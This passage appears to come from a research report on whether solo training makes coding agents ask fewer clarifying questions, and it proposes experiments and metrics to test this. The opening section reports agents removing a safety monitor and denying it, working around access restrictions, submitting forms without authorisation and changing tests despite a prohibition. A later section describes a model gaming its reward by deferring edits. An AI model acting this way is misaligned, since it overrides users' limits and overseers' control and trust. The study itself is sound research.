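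Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed similar behavior in October 2026, when it said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Over-persistence, meaning pushing on with a task too hard, might explain this, but the incident alone can't confirm it. Training that rewards finished work might cause over-persistence, whether or not the training includes a user, and so might instructions to keep going.

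Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude also overstepped, by submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have or by working around access restrictions. Some cases involved U.S. government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier.

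### Asking often and still overstepping

Anthropic reports both that Claude asks questions frequently and that it has taken actions it should not have. Both can be true because these behaviors often arise from different problems. An agent asks a clarifying question when it is unsure what the user wants. An agent that works around a restriction may know exactly what the user wants and treat the restriction as an obstacle. A model that has learned to pause when a request is ambiguous may not pause in that case, because the request doesn't seem ambiguous. The SWE-CoWork agents that changed tests despite a clear prohibition may be an example.

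An agent may ask several good questions while it plans and then meet an unexpected obstacle an hour later. The user's earlier answers don't settle how to handle the obstacle, but the agent may treat them as general permission to continue. A longer run gives it more chances to make this mistake.

A low failure rate per decision can add up over a session. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions per session that it should check with the user, and it checks each one 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 2% of sessions will include at least one unauthorized decision. That is close to the rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, even though this agent asks 20 questions in almost every session.

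The most dangerous actions are also too rare to affect an overall ask rate much. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, Anthropic found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that took all of these actions without checking could have nearly the same ask rate as one that checked before each.

The coupling claim predicts both fewer questions and more unilateral action, but the live records suggest that one can change without the other. A developer could train an agent to clarify vague requests without making it more likely to respect a restriction, so evidence about one behavior isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other.

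### No comparison group

Data from live sessions can't show how often Claude would have asked if Anthropic had trained it differently. For example, if Claude asks on 10% of complex tasks, it might have asked on 20% with less solo training, or on 2% without the clarification training. The Claude Code figures are consistent with both possibilities.

Users also decide whether to use Plan Mode, whether to approve actions automatically and which jobs to hand over, and in Anthropic's data these choices change with experience. Anthropic also found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. If the ask rate had changed over those months, the new mix of tasks might have been the reason.

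Both Anthropic studies cover interactive sessions, where a user is normally there to reply. They leave out the non-interactive use of Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of its activity. Non-interactive sessions most resemble benchmarks without a user, and an agent that needs an answer there may have no way to get one.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic relies on its own models to read the transcripts. Its researchers can't manually inspect customer data for privacy reasons, but they checked the autonomy classifications against internal data where possible. They found that Claude sometimes labeled a tool call as having human involvement when it had none, so Anthropic treats its estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop as an upper bound.

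Missing questions are probably even harder for a classifier to find. If Claude overlooks a gap while doing the work, a similar model reading the transcript may overlook it too. In the expertise study, Anthropic could check some labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labeled as creating or modifying code. The same check wouldn't work for missing questions, because there is no automatic record of a question that Claude should have asked.

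Zhang's study has the advantage that other researchers can read the public SWE-chat sessions and dispute its judgments. The study still relies on a language model to make those judgments, using rubrics that Claude Fable drafted and people reviewed and rewrote as needed.

The expertise study also doesn't show whether people later used or discarded the code. A session counts as a verified success if the classifier judges that the user's goal was met and there is firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. A session in which Claude guessed wrong about an unstated requirement can meet that standard if the user doesn't discover the mistake until after the session.

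## Studies that would settle the question

To find out how often a model would have asked if it had been trained differently, researchers have to train it both ways and compare the results. They can also make the comparison less directly, by following a model through its developer's training or by varying its harness or its users. The table lists five designs and the results that would support each claim.

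| Design | Supports coupling | Supports decoupling | Supports a common cause | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model with no user, a helpful user or an unhelpful user, then test it in a new harness | Models trained alone ask about fewer blockers, and further solo training undoes clarification training | Clarification training closes any gap, and the gap stays closed | No gap at any stage, leaving customer demand as a likelier cause | Outsiders, on small open models |
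| Test asking at every checkpoint of a developer's training | Asking falls during solo training | Asking rises with clarification training and holds through solo training | Asking stays near a target that the developer set for its customers | Developers |
| Run several models in several harnesses | Models with more solo training ask less in every harness | Models differ, but not according to their solo training | Product harnesses account for most of the variation | Outsiders, but only developers know the training |
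| Compare a model before and after its developer adds simulated users to training | Asking rises with the product's instructions unchanged | Little change if the developer already trained clarification | Asking rises, then returns to what customers want | Developers |
| Randomly assign users to different versions of a product | The solo-trained version asks less and makes more wrong assumptions | Both versions behave alike | Users prefer the version that asks less | Developers, or outsiders with a partner |

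### What to measure

An agent can ask more for bad reasons. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of live users. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Someone who looked only at the ask rate might have thought the agent was becoming more considerate.

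An agent can also ask less for good reasons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analyzed 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. But an agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. A model that learned to infer such requirements would ask its users fewer questions and serve them better.

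A study should therefore record at least five outcomes. The ask rate is the simplest. Blocker recall and question precision, as Trinh and colleagues define them, show whether the agent asked the right questions. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have one blocker each and the other 80 are complete. An agent that asks only about the 20 blockers and one that asks only on 20 of the complete tasks both have an ask rate of 20%, but the first has a blocker recall of 100% and the second has a blocker recall of 0%.

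The fourth outcome is harm from wrong assumptions, which can be measured by comparing the finished work with what the user needed. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a program checks five requirements for each task, and each possible failure has a written description of its consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. A study of asking could also record whether the agent disclosed its assumption and how much work was needed to correct it. The study should separately count actions that exceeded the user's permission.

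The fifth is user burden. *SWE-WhatIf* replays recorded coding sessions with new agents and multiplies the share of the user's goals that the agent meets by

(*n*<sub>real</sub> + 1)/(*n*<sub>sim</sub> + 1)

Here *n*<sub>real</sub> is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and *n*<sub>sim</sub> is the number the simulated user sent in the replay. If an agent meets 90% of the goals but needs eight messages where the original session needed five, it scores 0.9 × 6/9, or 60%. The formula counts a quick answer and a long correction equally, so a study should also record time and word counts. In simulations by Pranav M R and colleagues, training an assistant to ask better questions made conversations 190 to 368 words longer even with the same number of questions.

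### One model trained with three kinds of user

The most direct test would train copies of one open model on a set of software tasks, some of which leave out a requirement. One group has nobody to ask. A second group has a simulated user who knows the missing requirements and reveals them only when asked. A third has a user who replies but doesn't know the answers. In all three groups, the only reward is for passing hidden tests.

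The third group, with an unhelpful user, helps to explain any difference between the other two. If questions disappear because they don't improve the result, models in this group should stop asking too. If they keep asking, the presence of someone who replies may matter more than the reward. Liu and colleagues' simulated users are a useful example for this group because they don't know the missing requirements, which the agent can find in the project. The study also needs some requirements that only the helpful user can supply, to distinguish a model that has stopped asking from one that has learned to look things up.

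The starting model should already ask fairly often, or a finding of no effect would mean very little.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the controls. The team studied whether faulty hidden tests make SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training agents, worse training data. They compared three sets of 512 tasks: original tasks, tasks that had passed an audit, and the audited tasks with extra tests. The original and audited sets were similarly difficult; the untrained model passed 48.3% of its attempts on the original set and 49.8% on the audited set. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set with GRPO for 80 steps, using the same three random seeds, and fixed the rules for choosing the audited tasks before training on them.

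The team then ran two tests on code repositories that weren't in the training data. One also used a different harness and other programming languages. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than those trained on the original tasks. The team also tried a fourth set, which only replaced the original tasks that the untrained model never solved. It brought no such gain on average, so removing those tasks couldn't explain the audit's benefit.

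A study of asking could match its groups even more closely, because every group could train on identical tasks. But a helpful user also helps the model succeed more often, which changes how often it is rewarded and so how much it learns. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, suggest a way to examine this. They trained small models on logic puzzles in which one verdict earned a reward without any check, so the model could bluff. The other verdict earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the supporting evidence. In a control they call a lottery, the second verdict earned its reward at random, at the same rate as the starting model's evidence had passed the check.

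A similar control here would train models with a user who reveals missing requirements at random, whatever the agent asks, as often as the starting model's questions would have elicited them. If these models ask as much as those trained with the ordinary helpful user, occasional useful replies are enough to sustain asking. If they ask less, sustaining it probably requires that better questions get better answers.

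SWE-Gym could also supply issues with missing information. Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 incomplete issues by adding to each a requirement that the hidden tests enforced. On the issues they measured both before and after the repair, the untrained model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts after the repair. A new study could remove the added requirement from each issue and give it to the simulated user.

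One of their tasks closely resembles the scikit-learn case. The task is to add a deprecation warning to pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. All eight training attempts in one group added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore rewarded reproducing the sentence. This is direct evidence that training on such tasks can reward a lucky or remembered guess, though it doesn't show that the model became less likely to ask, because it had nobody to ask.

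For the final test, every model should work in a harness that resembles a product, with unfamiliar instructions and a new tool for reaching the user. Otherwise, models trained with a user would have an advantage because they already knew the tool. The requests should include complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. The study should also run some tasks with questions disabled, as Pranav M R and colleagues did, to check whether a group does better because it asks better questions or because it guesses better.

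If all three groups ask equally often, the first stage alone can't distinguish decoupling from a common cause. Both explanations are consistent with that result, and the experiment has no customers whose wishes could change.

### Whether asking survives more solo training

After the first test, half the models in each group would receive clarification training. The other half would train for equally long on complete tasks, so that extra training alone couldn't explain any difference. All the models would then do more solo training, with another test after each stage. The last test matters most for the decoupling claim, which holds only if clarification training still affects the model that developers release.

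De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that further harmless fine-tuning could erase other trained behaviors while leaving a model's capabilities intact. The behaviors survived better if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

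*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports an even more complete reversal in very small networks. The networks first learned to follow a rule of conduct, then trained in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. After 500 rounds, one type of network went from breaking the rule less than 1% of the time to 99.9%. Networks that kept replaying earlier examples almost never broke it. Task-only training can also have a lasting effect when it comes first. Some networks trained in that order still broke the rule about 10% of the time after much longer training in good conduct.

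Bottman and Oblomkov found a more durable effect. They first trained a model with a generous reward for honest answers and then cut the reward. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model was trained with the smaller reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. But the model was still rewarded for honest answers after the cut, whereas solo training gives no reward for questions. The proposed experiment should therefore include a version of the last stage in which a user is available on a few tasks, to test whether occasional practice is enough to preserve the habit of asking.

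### How many tasks and how many training runs

Suppose one group asks on 16% of tasks and another on 12%. The number of tasks needed in each group to detect this difference is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ask rates. The *z* values are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1056)/0.0016, or about 1,180 independent tasks per group. With 300 tasks per group, the number in HiL-Bench, the power would be about 29%. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent tasks. Giving both groups the same tasks can reduce the number required if the models tend to ask on the same ones.

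But testing on 1,180 tasks can show only that two particular models differ. The coupling claim is about the effect of a kind of training, and the same training can produce different models depending on random choices such as the order of the tasks. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's conditions, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended between 20% and 47% honest. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of success rates across seeds was 1.0 to 3.7 points, and leaving out a single run would have reversed the ranking of two of their training sets.

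Suppose the ask rate varies between training runs that differ only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A researcher trains one model with a user and one without, then tests each on 1,180 tasks. If training with a user has no effect on the ask rate, a test that accounts only for variation between tasks will still find a significant difference about 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding tasks raises this false positive rate, because it shrinks the estimated error without reducing the variation between seeds.

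The study therefore has to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. With the same assumed variation, detecting a fall of 4 points with 80% power would take about six runs per group, each tested on 1,180 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' runs took 168 to 401 GPU-hours each, so 18 runs for the three main groups would take roughly 3,000 to 7,200 GPU-hours. The simulated users, the later stages and the tests would add to that. Outside researchers could do this on a small open model, and Zhang and colleagues have released their data, code and settings. Repeating the experiment at the scale of a leading model would be much harder for them.

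### Following a developer's own training

Developers can measure how often a leading model asks as it trains by running the same test, with a fixed harness and simulated user, on every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can deploy a new checkpoint as often as every five hours and tests each one for regressions first. A test of asking could fit into such a process.

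Frequent checkpoints would give much more detail than the three stages available for Tülu 3. If the incentive argument is right, asking should fall fastest when the model asks on about half the tasks, and more slowly as questions become rare. The rate of decline should also depend on how often guesses succeed in training. A steady decline unrelated to how often the model asks or how often its guesses succeed would suggest another cause.

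A developer usually changes several things between stages. To help identify the cause, the developer could copy the model just before solo training, train one copy as usual, and give the other a user on some of the same tasks. This would be a version of the training experiment on the kind of model people use. Repeating it several times may be too expensive for the largest models, but repeating it on a smaller model from the same family could show how much the results vary between runs.

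A developer that adds simulated users to its normal training can also compare how often its models ask before and after the change. Suppose the old model asks the user about 12% of blockers and the new one asks about 18%. If a related model got the same update without simulated users and rose from 12% to 15%, only about 3 of the 6 percentage points would be due to the simulated users. This comparison assumes that the two models would otherwise have changed equally, and both have to run under the same product instructions.

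The quality of the simulated users also matters, both here and in the training experiment. One simulated user in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) wrote messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did. It also identified programming mistakes and proposed fixes. An agent trained with such a user may learn to rely on technical help that real users can't give.

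Simulated users can also seem realistic but still be poor for training agents. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people judged which of two sessions involved a real user, and they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which isn't reliably different from chance. But when *SWE-WhatIf* tested that simulator with agents that departed from the recorded session, the simulated user passively accepted the work or told the agent to continue at least once in 96% of replays. Another simulator, which was just given a list of goals, revealed requests too early in 78% of replays. A model can get good results with simulated users like these without learning to ask.

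### Separating the model from the harness

Outsiders can run a crossed test without training anything. Unlike *HiL-Dynamics*, which ran each agent mainly in its own product, it would put every model in every harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a balanced design of this kind, with several runs of every combination. For the ask rate, the same approach gives

*y*<sub>mhs</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>h</sub> + γ<sub>mh</sub> + ε<sub>mhs</sub>

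The ask rate *y* of model *m* in harness *h* on run *s* is the sum of the overall average, the separate effects of the model, the harness and their pairing, and the variation between runs.

Results can be badly misleading when most models are tested in only one harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed task success in 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. The harness appeared to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. Among the 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped, the model accounted for 81%, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. Those runs covered only ten models and ten harnesses, so the harness's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

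The harness may well matter more for asking than for coding success, because a product can prohibit questions. The pairing of model and harness could matter more too. Suppose one model asks on 20% of tasks in a research harness and 5% in a product, while another asks on 10% in both. The first has the higher average but asks half as often in the product, where people use it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar problem with safety tests, where the harness had little effect on average but its effect varied considerably between benchmarks. A crossed test of asking should therefore include several kinds of task and report the results for each pairing as well as the averages.

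Even a perfectly balanced test of released models can't show why they differ. Researchers could instead test the models from the first experiment, whose training they controlled. The crossed test would show whether an effect of solo training appears in every harness or only in some.

### Trials with real users

A randomized product trial could give people doing their own work either a model trained without a user or an otherwise identical model trained with one, keeping the harness and instructions the same. This would test the effect of training. A second trial could keep the model fixed and vary how readily its instructions tell it to ask. This would measure what customers want, which matters for the common-cause claim.

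Outside researchers can run such trials if they partner with a company that has a product. For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked with the company behind OpenHands to compare versions of its coding agent across 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. They randomly assigned each new conversation to a version and collected at least 150 ratings per version over two to three weeks. Changing the model altered satisfaction by about 6 to 8%, while showing users the agent's plan raised it by about 3%.

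Some of their results show why benchmark scores can't replace a trial. GPT-5 scored about 16% higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on *Ambig-SWE*, but users rated it about 6% lower on similar work. Users may have given as few as 35 ratings per batch for that work, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Ratings have other weaknesses in a study of how often agents ask questions. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who did tended to send more messages. Questions prompt extra messages, so a version that asks more could change who leaves a rating. Jackson and colleagues use measures that don't depend on ratings, such as whether the agent's edits remain in the code and whether the user expresses dissatisfaction in the next message. A trial could combine these with a check, several weeks later, for wrong assumptions.

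A long trial would also work better if it assigned each user, rather than each conversation, to one version of the agent. Someone who learns that an agent asks good questions may start writing shorter requests, then get worse results when the next conversation uses a version that guesses. Keeping users on one version for several weeks would let each group adapt, and would show whether people who at first find questions annoying come to value them.

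If users consistently prefer the version that asks less, and it causes no more harm, customer demand could explain why developers choose it. If users prefer the version that asks more, but the developer releases the one that asks less because it scores higher on a benchmark without a user, that would be direct evidence that such benchmarks make deployed agents less likely to ask by influencing which model is released. Showing this would require both the trial results and the developer's records of its release decisions.
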